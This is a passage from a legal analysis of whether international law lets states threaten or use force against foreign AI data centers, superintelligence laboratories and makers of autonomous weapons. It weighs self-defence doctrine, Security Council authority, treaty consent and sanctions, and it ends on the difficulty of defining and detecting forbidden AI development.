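How much this matters in practice is less clear. In *Technology and the Law of Jus Ante Bellum*, the law professor Asaf Lubin cites a study that examines ultimatums, written threats and domestic legislation as possible threats of force. On that approach, an act of Congress ordering strikes on foreign data centers could be an unlawful threat. But Lubin also finds the law on threats underdeveloped, and governments often threaten one another without being taken to court. In the Nicaragua case, the judges did not accept that large American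 military exercises near Nicaragua's border were an unlawful threat.

If those exercises were not a threat, a factory or a data center is hardly one either, unless its owner adds a demand. The rule also favours vagueness, because an open statement is the easiest kind of threat to condemn. Yudkowsky wants states to say openly what would make them strike, whereas under MAIM rivals can expect sabotage from one another without anyone announcing it.

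### Self-defence against an attack that has not happened

Article 51 of the UN Charter preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Some governments and lawyers read this literally to mean that a state must wait until the attack has begun. Others, including the American and British governments, think states keep an older right to strike first when an attack is about to happen.

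International lawyers trace the test for self-defence against an expected attack to the *Caroline*, an American steamer that was carrying men and supplies to Canadian rebels on an island in the Niagara River. In December 1837 British forces crossed to the American side at night, set the ship on fire and let the current take it towards the falls. At least one American died. Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, wrote in 1841 that Britain had to show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". It also had to show that its forces had done nothing unreasonable or excessive. The British envoy accepted this test the following year but maintained that Britain had met it.

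The *Caroline* test permits pre-emptive force, used against an imminent attack, but not preventive force, used against a more distant threat. In the *Caroline* incident itself, the rebels had already been firing at the Canadian shore, so it is not a pure example of striking first.

The Bush administration tried to loosen the test in its National Security Strategy of September 2002. It argued that the idea of an imminent threat had to change because terrorists and hostile governments seeking weapons of mass destruction would not mass armies at a border before attacking. It added that the United States might have to act even if it was uncertain about "the time and place of the enemy's attack". Like Article XII, the strategy called this pre-emption, although much of it would usually be defined as prevention.

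The idea won little support, even from allies. Britain's attorney general, Lord Goldsmith, advised his government in March 2003 that international law did not recognise the doctrine if it went beyond imminent attacks. A panel appointed by the UN secretary-general, Kofi Annan, reported in 2004 that a state may strike first if an attack is imminent, nothing else would stop it and the response is proportionate. The panel said a state that fears a more distant danger should take its evidence to the Security Council. It thought the risk of letting each government decide for itself was too great, because allowing one state to act this way would mean allowing every state to.

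When the United States invaded Iraq, its letter to the Security Council relied mainly on the Council's earlier resolutions about Iraq, so the invasion did not really test the doctrine. In 2005, in a case between Congo and Uganda, the International Court of Justice said that Article 51 does not let a state use force to protect "perceived security interests" beyond what the article allows. The Security Council had also condemned the Osirak strike, which Yudkowsky cites as a precedent.

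Some governments have since broadened what counts as "imminent" while still requiring that a threat be imminent. In January 2017 another British attorney general, Jeremy Wright, endorsed a list of factors for judging imminence, including how likely an attack is, how much harm it would do, and whether there will be another chance to stop it. Lawyers had developed the list for terrorist groups that were already attacking people, but this version of the law is the most useful to someone who fears superintelligence and wants to justify using force to prevent it.

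### A drone factory and an almost finished superintelligence

International law does not allow preventive force. A state that bombed a factory making autonomous drones in a neighbouring country at peace would be using such force, because nobody there has decided to attack anyone. The drones may sit in a warehouse for ten years or go to a buyer on another continent.

A state could, however, strike first under the Caroline test if its neighbour had drones on trucks near the border, with their targets programmed and an order to launch at dawn. The same would be true if the trucks carried ordinary rockets. Autonomy makes only a small difference, because a swarm that needs no pilots may give less warning. In a war already under way, a drone factory is an ordinary military target, so Ukraine does not need a ban on autonomous weapons to justify attacking one in Russia.

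Superintelligence is a harder case. Suppose a government had excellent evidence that a foreign company would, within a week, finish a system that would probably kill everyone. The scale of the harm and the lack of a later chance to prevent it would make this a strong case under the factors Wright lists.

The company wants to sell a product and its government wants to tax it, so neither is attacking another state. When the International Court of Justice considered in 2003 whether Iran had attacked American shipping, it asked whether Iran had aimed a missile and a mine at American vessels. The risk of an accident is not an armed attack in this sense, even if the accident would kill more people than any war. A country that fears its neighbour's badly run nuclear reactor can protest, sue or press for inspections, but it has no recognised right to bomb the reactor.

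The 1996 opinion gives a little support to the argument that states should not have to wait for an "attack" when everyone's survival is at risk. The judges could not decide whether a state might lawfully use nuclear weapons in self-defence if its survival was at stake, which suggests that courts hesitate to enforce rules when the consequences could be that severe. But they were asking which weapons a state may use when it already has a right to defend itself. They did not suggest that a threat to survival creates that right without an attack.

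If the builder is a hostile government seeking world domination, there may be plenty of hostile intent, but the difficulty is that the attack is still some way off. It may never come if the government would rather use its superiority to bargain. The case for MAIM relies mostly on this danger, which is the kind that the 2004 panel wanted states to take to the Security Council.

The legal case for a strike is strongest in the last days before completion, when the developer may already have copied the model to other sites. An attacker would therefore prefer to destroy the building before the chips arrive, but the legal case is weaker then because the danger is months or years away and there is plenty of time to deliberate. Yudkowsky's own example, a GPU cluster under construction, falls in this earlier period.

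The fear of superintelligence fits a plea of necessity better than a claim of self-defence. The International Law Commission, a body of lawyers that drafts rules for the UN, set out this plea in its 2001 articles on state responsibility. Under the articles, a state may break an obligation if that is the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril. One of the Commission's examples is the Liberian tanker *Torrey Canyon*, which ran aground off Cornwall, outside British waters, in March 1967. Britain bombed the wreck to burn the oil before it reached the coast, and nobody protested.

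A foreign data center stands on another state's territory and probably has people in it, unlike an abandoned ship on a reef. The Commission also ruled out necessity as an excuse for breaking a peremptory rule, one so basic that states cannot set it aside, and gave the ban on aggression as an example. A few lawyers think a small strike might not count as aggression, but that is a weak basis for bombing a nuclear-armed state.

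### Asking the Security Council

Under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, the Security Council can declare a situation a "threat to the peace" and then impose sanctions or authorise force, without finding that anyone has attacked or broken the law. In 1992 it declared that the spread of weapons of mass destruction was a threat to international peace. In 2006 it imposed sanctions on North Korea after a nuclear test, but limited itself to measures short of force.

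The UN Security Council could set a worldwide limit on AI training and authorise states to enforce it. Its decisions bind all UN members, so a country could not avoid the limit by staying out of a superintelligence treaty.

A Security Council resolution needs nine votes out of fifteen and no veto from the United States, China, Russia, Britain or France. The Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain only when the Council votes on settling the dispute peacefully, so a permanent member can veto the use of force against itself. Both of the countries closest to building superintelligence have a veto. The Council could lawfully authorise a strike on a data center in Brazil if the permanent members agreed, but it is very unlikely to authorise one in Texas, because the United States could veto it. The Council will not authorise force over autonomous weapons for now, since the United States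 and Russia will not accept even a binding protocol on them.

The UN General Assembly has claimed since 1950 that it can recommend collective action when a veto prevents the Security Council from acting. No state can veto the Assembly's resolutions, and the vote of October 2026 showed that most countries want rules on autonomous weapons. But a recommendation does not authorise force, and most lawyers doubt that it could make an otherwise illegal airstrike lawful.

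### Agreeing in advance to be attacked

A government may invite foreign troops onto its territory, and their use of force there does not violate Article 2(4). The Lieber Institute's *The Niger Coup and the Prospect of ECOWAS Military Intervention* describes such interventions as lawful from the start. Article XII depends on a more ambitious claim, that the consent a party gave when it joined the agreement would still count years later, even if its government was demanding that the attackers stop.

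States have made agreements of roughly this kind. In the 1960 Treaty of Guarantee, Britain, Greece and Turkey promised to keep Cyprus independent and to prevent its partition or its union with another country. If someone broke the treaty, the three were to consult one another, as the Cyprus Mail's *The influence of guarantors in Cyprus talks* (2025) recounts. If they could not agree on joint action, Article IV reserved to each "the right to take action" on its own, solely to restore the arrangements of 1960.

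In July 1974 officers backed by the Greek junta overthrew the Cypriot president, and Turkey invaded five days later. Turkey's main legal argument was the 1960 Treaty of Guarantee, according to *International Law on the Turkish Military Intervention of Cyprus* (Kareklas, 2022). Lawyers have argued ever since about whether the "action" allowed by Article IV of the treaty included military action. An opinion on the website of the Turkish Ministry of Foreign Affairs, which has an obvious interest in the answer, records the more basic objection that if Article IV did allow one state to use force on its own, it was void because it conflicted with *jus cogens*, the peremptory rules that no treaty can override.

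The clause did not restrain the intervention very well. Turkey launched a second offensive in August, took more than a third of the island and still has troops there. The clause gave a right to restore the arrangements of 1960, but the intervention ended in the partition that the treaty was meant to prevent. Article XII's ban on using a strike as a pretext for taking territory would have to restrain much larger armies.

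Article 4(h) of the African Union's Constitutive Act, adopted in 2000, gives the Union a right to intervene in a member state in cases of war crimes, genocide and crimes against humanity. The list does not include building weapons. Any intervention requires a collective decision by the Union's Assembly of heads of state. In December 2015, the Union's Peace and Security Council proposed sending 5,000 troops to Burundi. Burundi refused to accept them, and the Assembly decided not to send them without its consent.

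West African states went a little further in a 1999 protocol that lets their regional bloc, ECOWAS, intervene when someone overthrows an elected government. After the coup in Niger in July 2023, the bloc threatened force and put troops on standby. Mali and Burkina Faso replied that they would treat an intervention as a declaration of war on themselves, and ECOWAS never sent the troops.

Captain Peter Konchak, an American army lawyer, argues in *An Option for ECOWAS* (2024) that it would have been lawful for ECOWAS to use force in Niger. The ban on force protects each state's authority over the use of force on its own territory, he reasons, and a state may sign some of that authority away. Since it can even agree to be absorbed by another country, it must be able to agree to something less. He sees the UN Charter as an example, because every member has accepted that the Security Council may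 authorise force against it. In his view, Niger remained bound by the ECOWAS protocol until a year after giving notice that it was leaving.

The comparison with absorption is weaker than it looks, because a state that merges with another has no government left to object, while a party to the superintelligence agreement would still have a government and a population living near the data center. Konchak also infers a lot from silence. For example, he treats the lack of condemnation from the Security Council as evidence that the protocol is valid, although several Council members stressed that they were not authorising force when ECOWAS sent troops into The Gambia in 2017.

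*Ambiguity Is Not Authorization*, a Just Security article about American threats to retake the Panama Canal, describes two views among other lawyers. Some think advance consent is invalid unless the government also agrees when force is used. Most think consent by treaty can be enough, but that the state may withdraw it at any moment, whatever the treaty says about notice. The International Court of Justice seems to agree with the majority. In the Congo case, it accepted that Congo had allowed Ugandan troops in, and held that Congo could withdraw its consent without any formalities.

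If that is right, Article XII would be nearly useless as a legal basis for a strike on a party, because a party such as China could withdraw its consent even after the bombers had taken off. On the predominant view, the companion draft's 12-month notice period could not keep consent to force in effect either.

The examples also differ from Article XII in who objects. In Niger the objectors were soldiers who had just seized power, so the bloc could say that they did not speak for the country. David Wippman argued in 1996 that coup leaders who have not yet consolidated their control should not be able to cancel their country's earlier consent (*Military Intervention, Regional Organizations, and Host-State Consent*). But if an effective government withdraws its consent, the foreign forces must ordinarily leave. An American president who refused to shut down a data center would head an effective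 government, and nobody else could plausibly consent for the United States.

Article XII has a legal advantage over older clauses because it explicitly lists military action, and consent to force must be clear. Just Security argues that the treaty on the Panama Canal's neutrality fails this test, since the US Senate added one reservation that allowed military force in Panama and another that disclaimed any right of intervention. However, Article XII does not define its standard of "credible evidence", which leaves a party unsure what it has consented to.

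Some of the same effect may be possible without force. The draft by Scher and colleagues envisages chips that the Executive Council could turn off remotely if it cannot verify what they are doing. A state that installed such chips would have agreed to a safeguard on its own property, and nobody would need to fly over its territory. It could still try to disable the remote switch, but other states would probably notice and so learn of the violation earlier than they otherwise might.

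### States that never joined

None of this justifies force against a state outside the agreement, because under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty creates no obligations for a state that has not consented to it. Two countries can't make an attack on a third lawful by agreement, and Konchak, who takes the broadest view of consent, says such an agreement would be void. Article XII's extension of Protective Actions to non-parties therefore gives the attacker no new legal right. The attacker would still have to prove self-defence or seek authorization from the Security Council.

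In their drafting notes, Scher and colleagues also present safety from attack as a reason to join, listing the ability to make and own AI chips "without a protective response from other states" among the benefits of membership. This may be good bargaining, but it creates a legal problem, because the Vienna Convention voids any treaty procured by threatening force in violation of the Charter. A country that joined because it feared airstrikes could later argue that it had never validly consented to the limits on AI or to Article XII.

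Ordinary pressure does not invalidate a treaty. According to the opinion on the Turkish ministry's website, unequal bargaining power is not coercion, and that point is well supported. The United States and China could lawfully refuse to sell chips to a country that stayed out of the treaty, or threaten to cut off its aid. To keep the treaty valid, they would have to avoid threatening military force.

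If nearly all states accepted a ban, it could eventually become customary law, which binds even states that never signed a treaty. Even then, a state that had objected consistently from the start could usually claim an exemption, and the states most likely to object are those with AI industries.

### What a breach allows

If a party secretly trained a forbidden model, the other parties could take countermeasures, acts that would normally be illegal but that the law permits in response to an earlier wrong. They might stop honouring a trade agreement or an air transport treaty with the offender until it complied. Under the International Law Commission's articles, countermeasures must be proportionate and, as far as possible, reversible, and they may not include the threat or use of force.

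The Nicaragua judgment supports the same conclusion. The US Congress had accused Nicaragua of breaking a promise to the Organization of American States to hold free elections. The International Court of Justice found that Nicaragua had made only a political pledge. Even a legally binding promise would not have helped the United States, because Nicaragua had dealt with the Organization, which alone could monitor the matter and could not have authorised force itself. The Court held that breaching such a commitment "cannot justify the use of force against a sovereign State". The rule on countermeasures makes no exception for arms treaties, although breaking one is arguably more dangerous than breaking a promise to hold elections.

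Parties may also suspend a treaty after a serious breach. The Vienna Convention makes this easier when one party's breach radically changes the position of all the others, as it might in arms control. Suspension suits a treaty on tanks because it lets a country rearm if its rival cheats. Suspending a treaty on superintelligence would be perverse, because it would free the other parties to build a technology they all believed would kill them.

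A state that has not joined a treaty banning autonomous weapons does not breach it by developing them, so other states cannot respond with countermeasures. They can still take unfriendly but lawful steps, such as visa bans, export controls and refusing to do business.

Sabotage by computer is harder to classify. A worm that wrecks machinery is probably a use of force, as a group of lawyers convened by NATO's cyber defence centre in Estonia concluded about Stuxnet. Corrupting a training run to make the model useless does no physical damage, and it might qualify as a countermeasure against a party in breach. Against anyone else it would probably be unlawful interference, although Lubin points out that states disagree about how far sovereignty protects computer networks. The Pentagon's general counsel said in 2020 that not every intrusion was illegal. The legality of MAIM's milder steps is therefore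 uncertain, but an unprovoked missile strike on a data center would clearly be illegal.

### How little the law reaches the laboratory

Some writers think the law's main defect is that it applies too late. Lubin imagines a fleet of AI drones trained on past fighting in open countryside. An army sends it into a city, where it flags people repairing rooftop antennas as suspicious. It raises so many alerts that the officers who are supposed to check them start approving strikes without looking. The designers made the fatal mistakes in peacetime, perhaps years earlier, but most of the law of armed conflict applies only once fighting begins. War crimes also require a link to an armed conflict.

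The Article 36 duty to review new weapons is an exception, but Lubin finds it weak. The United States, India, Iran and Israel have not joined the protocol that contains it. Of the 174 states that have, only a few publicly acknowledge conducting reviews. It is also doubtful whether the duty covers military software that isn't itself a weapon, such as a program that recommends targets.

He wants lawyers to develop *jus ante bellum*, a law on just preparation for war. This could be a new treaty on military AI or a broader reading of existing rules. Regan and Davidovic discuss the same idea as a matter of ethics. They think a state may develop AI-enabled weapons to protect its people, but must test them rigorously and check before deployment that they can comply with international law. It must also avoid alarming other states so much that they rush out their own weapons without proper testing.

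These arguments support earlier regulation but not earlier use of force. If Lubin's approach prevailed, careless design could become a breach of international law, and other states could demand an explanation or take countermeasures long before a drone flew, but they still could not bomb the design office. A threat to destroy foreign AI projects is also hard to reconcile with Regan and Davidovic's second duty, because it would alarm the states that received it.

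### What would have to change

The Security Council could act under existing law. If its five permanent members feared superintelligence as Yudkowsky does, they could limit training runs worldwide and authorise strikes on violators other than themselves. This is the only dependable way to make force lawful against states that have not joined a treaty.

To allow strikes on a party without the Council's approval, states would have to accept that a state can give consent to force that it cannot later withdraw, at least for a fixed period. A treaty could say so expressly, but a court might refuse to enforce the clause. The arrangement would be easier to defend if a broad council had to approve each strike beforehand, as the African Union requires, instead of reviewing it afterwards under Article XII.

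A right to strike any state unilaterally would require a new understanding of self-defence, in which a project can count as an attack because of the danger it creates, whatever its makers intend. States could establish this right by amending the UN Charter, which requires ratification by two-thirds of UN members, including all five permanent members of the Security Council. The law could also change through practice, if governments carried out such strikes and others accepted them. Either way, every government would acquire the same right. Russia, for example, could invoke it to strike a data center in Estonia, and would initially decide for itself how dangerous the data center was.

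International law is even further from allowing force against a state for developing autonomous weapons. States would first have to ban their development and then add a clause allowing members to use force to uphold the ban. No major arms control treaty in effect today allows one member to attack another for violating it.

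## Whether a state may act against private developers on another state's soil

The law can let every navy seize pirate ships on the high seas because doing so intrudes on nobody's territory. The strong version of the piracy proposal would let any state use force against a developer wherever he is, but piracy law gives states no right to enter other countries. Even real pirates can often escape a foreign warship by entering a state's territorial sea, which extends 12 nautical miles from the coast, because the warship must normally stop there unless the coastal state allows it to continue.

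Universal jurisdiction lets a court try a suspect but does not let the police seize him abroad. In May 1960 Israeli agents kidnapped Adolf Eichmann in Buenos Aires. Few people wanted him to go free, but Argentina complained, and the Security Council asked Israel to make "appropriate reparation". Argentina settled for a joint statement that the kidnappers had violated its rights, and Israel kept Eichmann, tried him and hanged him. A government that kidnapped an AI researcher might also manage to keep him, but it would have broken the law, and other governments would probably be less forgiving.

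### The exception for Somalia

In 2008 the UN Security Council let foreign forces pursue pirates into Somalia's territorial waters. The pirates were hijacking ships, including some that carried food aid, and Somalia's Transitional Federal Government could not patrol the waters itself. Resolution 1816, adopted unanimously on 2 June, allowed states cooperating with the government to enter the waters for six months and use "all necessary means" to suppress piracy there, as they already could on the high seas. The Somali government decided which states could take part, since it had to notify the UN secretary-general of each one in advance.

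The pirates' bases were on land, so on 16 December the Council adopted resolution 1851, which the United States had proposed. It allowed the same states, for about a year, to take "all necessary measures that are appropriate in Somalia". An earlier draft had referred to action "ashore" and in Somali airspace, but the sponsors dropped both references to overcome objections from Indonesia and others, according to The Daily Star's *UN empowers land operations against Somali pirates*. Britain's foreign secretary, David Miliband, told the Council after the vote that the text still allowed force on land. South Africa's ambassador feared that innocent Somalis could become victims, according to the UN (2008) summary of the meeting.

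The delegates were careful to prevent the resolutions from being cited elsewhere. Paragraph 10 of the UN Security Council's *Resolution 1851* (2008) states that the authorization applies only to Somalia, does not establish customary international law, and was given only after the Council received the Somali government's letter of consent. Resolution 1816 had already included the same three points. The UN (2008) reported that Indonesia had pressed for them in June, and that South Africa had added that the threat to peace was the situation in Somalia, not piracy in itself. If the Council would not hold that piracy justifies entering a country, it is hard to derive a right to enter one to act against AI developers, whom no treaty treats as pirates.

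The European Union used this authority on land in 2012, after the Council had renewed it several times. EU governments decided in March to let their naval force destroy pirate supplies on the shore, and on 15 May it attacked a pirate base from the air. The EU Naval Force (2012) reported that no troops landed, that surveillance suggested no Somalis were hurt, and that the Somali government supported the operation. AIN's *EU Forces Take Anti-Piracy Fight to the Somali Coast* (2012) cites reports that the aircraft destroyed at least five fast boats and some fuel.

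The force's commander, Rear Admiral Duncan Potts, called the raid "merely an extension" of its work at sea. He was right in military terms, but his ships needed permission from both the Somali government and the Security Council to burn boats on a beach, whereas they could stop pirates on the high seas without anyone's permission.

This raid is about the closest precedent for a lawful attack on a drone workshop, because the Europeans destroyed equipment before pirates could use it in another attack. However, Somali pirates had already been hijacking ships for years, and the government that consented to the raid controlled little of its own coast and badly wanted help. A government proud of its AI industry would not give such consent.

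### When the host state cannot or will not act

Some states claim a right to enter without either permission when a private group has attacked them from a country that will not or cannot stop it. They rely on the unwilling-or-unable test, which O'Connell rejects. The best-known account of the test is *Unwilling or Unable*, by Ashley Deeks (2012), a law professor at the University of Virginia. She traces the test to the old law of neutrality, which let a country at war act against enemy forces sheltering in a neutral country that failed to expel them. The test rests on the rule that force must be necessary, which it is not if the host can and will deal with the group itself.

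Deeks complained that neither states nor scholars had explained what the test requires, which undercut its legitimacy. She proposed that the victim state first seek the host's consent or cooperation, ask it to deal with the threat, and give it time to respond. The victim should also judge fairly how much control the host has over the area and whether the host's plan for dealing with the threat would work. The victim could skip the request if it had strong reasons to think the host was colluding with the group or would warn it.

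In the same year Daniel Bethlehem, formerly the British Foreign Office's chief legal adviser, published sixteen principles on self-defence against private groups, including the factors for judging imminence that Jeremy Wright later endorsed. Bethlehem would excuse a state from obtaining the host state's consent if it had a reasonable and objective basis for thinking the host was colluding with the group, or was unwilling or unable to restrain it. He would also allow force against people who give an attacking group material support essential to its attacks. This could include a person who builds the group's drones, but only if the group is attacking or about to attack.

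Deeks writes in *Who Is on Board with "Unwilling or Unable"?* that a growing number of states accept the test. The United States, Canada, Australia and Turkey relied on versions of it in 2014 and 2015 to justify bombing Islamic State in Syria without Syria's consent. Syria objected. Mexico and Brazil have since argued against the test at the UN, and China has insisted on the host state's consent. Most governments have not committed themselves.

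Opinio Juris' *The Seemingly Inexorable March of “Unwilling or Unable” Through the Academy* (2015) objects that scholars were treating the test as settled law by citing Deeks, who herself had "found no cases" of states clearly asserting that they followed it out of legal obligation. A custom becomes law only if states follow it because they think the law requires or permits it. The letters about Syria weaken this objection somewhat, but a dozen or so governments, several of them military allies, cannot make a rule for all states.

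Even if the test is good law, it does not cover developers. Its supporters tie it to an armed attack, and building a drone or training a model is not one. The test concerns where a state may defend itself once it has a right to do so. Deeks and Bethlehem were writing about groups that attack people, and neither proposed using the test against AI developers.

### The strikes on alleged drug boats

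Since 2 September 2025, the United States has used military force against private suspects, attacking boats in the Caribbean and the eastern Pacific that it says carry drugs. After a strike on 30 November 2026, the Associated Press put the dead at 246 or more and UPI at 249 or more, according to Inquisitr's *US military kills 6 in Caribbean strike on alleged drug-trafficking boat* (2026). *US military strikes on alleged drug vessels have killed at least 249 people* (Rios, Schmitz and Stiles, 2026) also reports that the strikes have destroyed at least 81 vessels. The Washington Office on Latin America, a research and advocacy group, has a count of 249 that includes about 23 people who survived a strike but were not recovered from the sea, according to *US Boat Strike Kills Six After Month-Long Pause* (2026).

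The Trump administration told Congress that it is in an "armed conflict" with drug cartels and that the dead were "unlawful combatants". According to the Latin Times (2026), it cites a classified Justice Department finding, which it says allows lethal action without judicial review. CNN has reported that the legal opinion covers a secret list of at least two dozen cartels and suspected traffickers, according to ABC17 News. The legal case depends mostly on the claim of armed conflict, because in a war soldiers may kill enemy fighters without first trying to arrest them. In peacetime, a navy needs the flag state's permission to board a ship it suspects of smuggling drugs, unless the ship has no nationality. After boarding, the navy is supposed to detain the crew.

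Critics say there is no such war. In *Unprovoked lethal strikes by the United States against vessels at sea* (Tidball-Binz, Saul and Katrougalos, 2025), three independent experts appointed by the UN warned that the attacks appeared to be unlawful killings on a government's orders. One of them, Ben Saul, set out the case against the strikes in a submission to the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights, *Human rights situation in extraterritorial security operations* (Saul, 2026). The Commission held a hearing on the matter on 13 March 2026, which the ACLU's *United Nations Special Rapporteur Ben Saul Remarks to March 2026 Hearing* (2026) calls the first of its kind.

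On 2 September, Saul, Tidball-Binz and colleagues (2026, *United States*) demanded an end to the killings. On 20 September, Saul reported "reasonable grounds to believe" that the strikes amount to murder as a crime against humanity. This is the most serious finding so far from anyone with a UN mandate, but it does not bind the United States.

None of the dead had been charged with a crime, according to JURIST's *UN experts demand an end to unlawful killings by the US* (2026). The families of two Trinidadians have sued, saying the men were on their way home from farm work in Venezuela. Ecuadorian fishermen who survived a strike have also sued. Saul also cites growing evidence that the campaign has not reduced drug trafficking in the United States.

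All this happened at sea, mostly without entering another country. A strike on a workshop or laboratory would face the same objections, as well as the host state's. Mistakes would also be easier to make, because a boarding party can search a boat for cocaine in an afternoon, whereas the evidence against a programmer may be a disputed reading of what some software is for. Still, the strikes have continued for fifteen months despite the objections, so legal objections alone might not stop a great power from attacking a foreign laboratory.

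### An armed group building drones in a weak state

Suppose a militia assembles autonomous drones from commercial parts in a country whose government controls little outside the capital. The militia's members are responsible for how they use the drones. The government is responsible for the militia's acts only if it directs or controls them, but it has a separate duty not to knowingly let people use its territory to harm other states.

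The International Court of Justice stated this duty in 1949. Two British destroyers had hit mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel in October 1946, and more than 40 sailors died. The Court held Albania liable because it must have known about the mines and had warned nobody. But the Royal Navy had then swept the channel without Albania's permission, partly to collect the mines as evidence, and the Court held that this violated Albania's sovereignty. So even a state harmed by a host state's failure could not send in its forces to investigate.

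A government that cannot reach the militia's valley does not break this duty merely by failing to stop the work. But it must try, and it would struggle to show that it had tried if it refused all offers of help.

If the militia is already attacking a neighbour, states that accept the unwilling-or-unable test would let the neighbour bomb the workshop, whether or not the drones were autonomous. Those states would not allow a strike merely because the militia had built the drones. The better course is to ask the local government for permission, as in Somalia, since it is probably fighting the same militia and may be glad to agree.

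Security Council resolution 1540, adopted in April 2004, is the best existing model for acting against private weapons makers without force. It requires every state to outlaw the making, possession and transfer of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons by private groups, and to control exports of the materials. It binds all UN members, including those that never joined the treaties on these weapons. The resolution also covers means of delivery, including unmanned systems, but only those specially designed to carry such weapons, so it applies to a drone built to spray nerve gas but not to one carrying a grenade.

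Resolution 1540 does not authorise force. Each government enforces it at home and reports to a committee, and many weak states lack the customs officers and prosecutors to enforce it well. Since 2001 the Security Council has separately required states to keep weapons from terrorists, and in 2017 it specifically mentioned drones and their components.

The Security Council could extend the approach of resolution 1540 to autonomous weapons in private hands. The United States and Russia oppose binding limits on their own armies, but they might well agree to keep these weapons from militias.

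Extradition is more useful against the militia's suppliers than against its fighters. Thai police arrested the Russian arms dealer Viktor Bout in Bangkok in 2008, after American agents posing as Colombian rebels had offered to buy missiles from him. Thailand extradited him in 2010, and an American court convicted him the next year. The extradition took more than two years and was possible only because Bout had travelled to Thailand.

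### A licensed arms company in a strong state

All of these tools are much less suited to use against a company that makes autonomous drones under a government licence, because a government backs the company. That government is not automatically responsible for everything the company does, but it is responsible for its own decision to license the factory, which breaks no rule unless the state has joined a ban. If the government lets the company export drones to a buyer, knowing that the buyer will use them for war crimes, it may share responsibility for those crimes.

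Bombing a private developer's factory would be an attack on the state where it is located. This holds even if the developer's drones end up with rebels abroad, because the International Court of Justice held in the Nicaragua case that supplying rebels with weapons is not in itself an armed attack. The state the rebels are fighting can still complain of unlawful intervention.

Extradition would almost certainly fail. Most extradition treaties require the act to be a crime in both countries, and here the country asked to extradite the engineers has licensed their work. Many countries also refuse to extradite their own citizens.

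Sanctions are more promising. In October 2024 China imposed them on Skydio, the largest American drone maker, over its business with Taiwan. Skydio lost its main source of batteries and had to ration them to one per drone. A group of states that controlled the supply of some essential part could do the same to a company that broke a ban on autonomous weapons. But most of the states with such control are building these weapons themselves.

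States could also try to stop the drones on their way to a buyer. In December 2002 a Spanish frigate intercepted the *So San*, a freighter sailing from North Korea, and found 15 Scud missiles hidden under bags of cement. Yemen said it had bought them. The United States, which had asked for the interception, let the ship go because no law prohibited Yemen from receiving the missiles. A shipment of autonomous drones would raise the same problem today, because the right to stop a ship is separate from the right to keep its cargo.

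The following year the United States and ten other countries set up the Proliferation Security Initiative, whose members promise to intercept nuclear, chemical and biological weapons cargo using the powers they already have. They can search ships in their own ports, and ships at sea with the flag state's consent. A large share of the world's merchant ships fly Liberia's flag, and in 2004 Liberia agreed that American forces may board a suspect ship if Liberia does not answer their request within two hours. States that wanted to intercept autonomous weapons could sign similar agreements. A strong exporter could avoid them by using ships under its own flag or by flying the weapons to the buyer.

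### An AI laboratory that moves outside the treaty

Suppose the United States and China have joined the draft superintelligence agreement, and an American laboratory moves to a small country that has not. The host might welcome the laboratory for the jobs and prestige. Chesterman (2025) observes in *Silicon Sovereigns* that states outside the European Union have already hesitated to pass new AI laws for fear of losing a competitive advantage or driving innovation elsewhere.

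The host has broken no promise, so its responsibility depends on whether general international law already requires it to regulate dangerous AI. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that it does. They start from the precautionary principle, which they consider a general principle of international law. It holds that governments should not put off preventive measures for lack of scientific certainty when the harm could be serious and irreversible. They argue that this principle, combined with the human right to life, obliges states to act against the risk of AI causing human extinction, even though nobody knows how large that risk is.

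Two other sources support this view. The International Law Commission's 2001 articles on preventing harm across borders cover activities with a low probability of causing disastrous harm, and recommend that states require prior authorization for them. The International Court of Justice said in its 2025 opinion on climate change that a state can be responsible for failing to regulate private companies' emissions.

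But the argument has several weaknesses. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that lawyers still debate exactly what the precautionary principle requires, and the United States has long denied that it is binding law. The Commission's articles deal with harm through physical consequences and were written with things like chemical plants and dams in mind. A duty to regulate is also weaker than a duty to prohibit, since the host state could license the laboratory, send in auditors, and let it carry on. If the host did nothing, other states could take it to court where a court had jurisdiction, or use countermeasures, which may not involve force.

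The argument also fits superintelligence better than autonomous weapons, which are unlikely to harm anyone abroad until somebody decides to use them.

The United States, which the laboratory left, has more practical powers. It could make forbidden AI work a crime for its citizens wherever they live, and arrest those who return. It could freeze the company's assets and bar American customers from paying it. Most importantly, it could cut off the supply of chips, since American companies design most of the advanced ones. Intercepting chips at sea would be less useful, because one worth tens of thousands of dollars is light enough to send by air.

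The Security Council is also more likely to act in this case than in the other two, provided the host has no ally with a veto. If the United States and China wanted the laboratory closed, the Council could order every state to ban private companies from such training, as it did for chemical weapons in resolution 1540. If that failed, it could authorise force without the host's consent, although in Somalia it had that consent.

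## Whether forbidden development can be defined and detected

A government has to find out that a developer has broken the ban before it can freeze his bank account or bomb his laboratory. If the penalty is force, the ban must define a violation that outsiders can see and that other governments will believe has occurred. Warships came close to meeting this standard, but autonomy is far harder to see. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited battleships without providing for any inspections. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth 2022) suggests this was perhaps because the treaty's members expected to notice a rival building one.

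### Piloted today, autonomous tomorrow

A small drone with a camera, a radio, a processor and an explosive charge may be autonomous or not, depending on its program. It could send video to a soldier, who steers it into a truck, or it could look for trucks and choose one itself. Neither a photograph of the drone nor a complete list of its parts would show which program it runs. The radio is little evidence that a soldier steers it, since an autonomous drone may carry one too.

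Some weapons change category between missions. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) write in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* that a loitering munition, a drone that circles until it finds something to crash into, may switch between attacks that a person authorizes and attacks that its AI carries out. Scharre and Lamberth note that software updates spread much faster than anyone can build missiles or enrichment plants, so an army could turn ten thousand lawful drones into forbidden ones overnight.

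Monitoring trade in components is less useful for detecting autonomous weapons than it was for nuclear weapons. *Toward a Ban on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, written by a supporter of a ban after UN talks in April 2016, describes lethal autonomy as a set of features that can be added to many weapons, and concedes that such weapons are fairly easy to assemble from civilian technology. Software that counts cars in a parking lot can be adapted to find trucks on a road, and a customs officer cannot tell which use the buyer intends.

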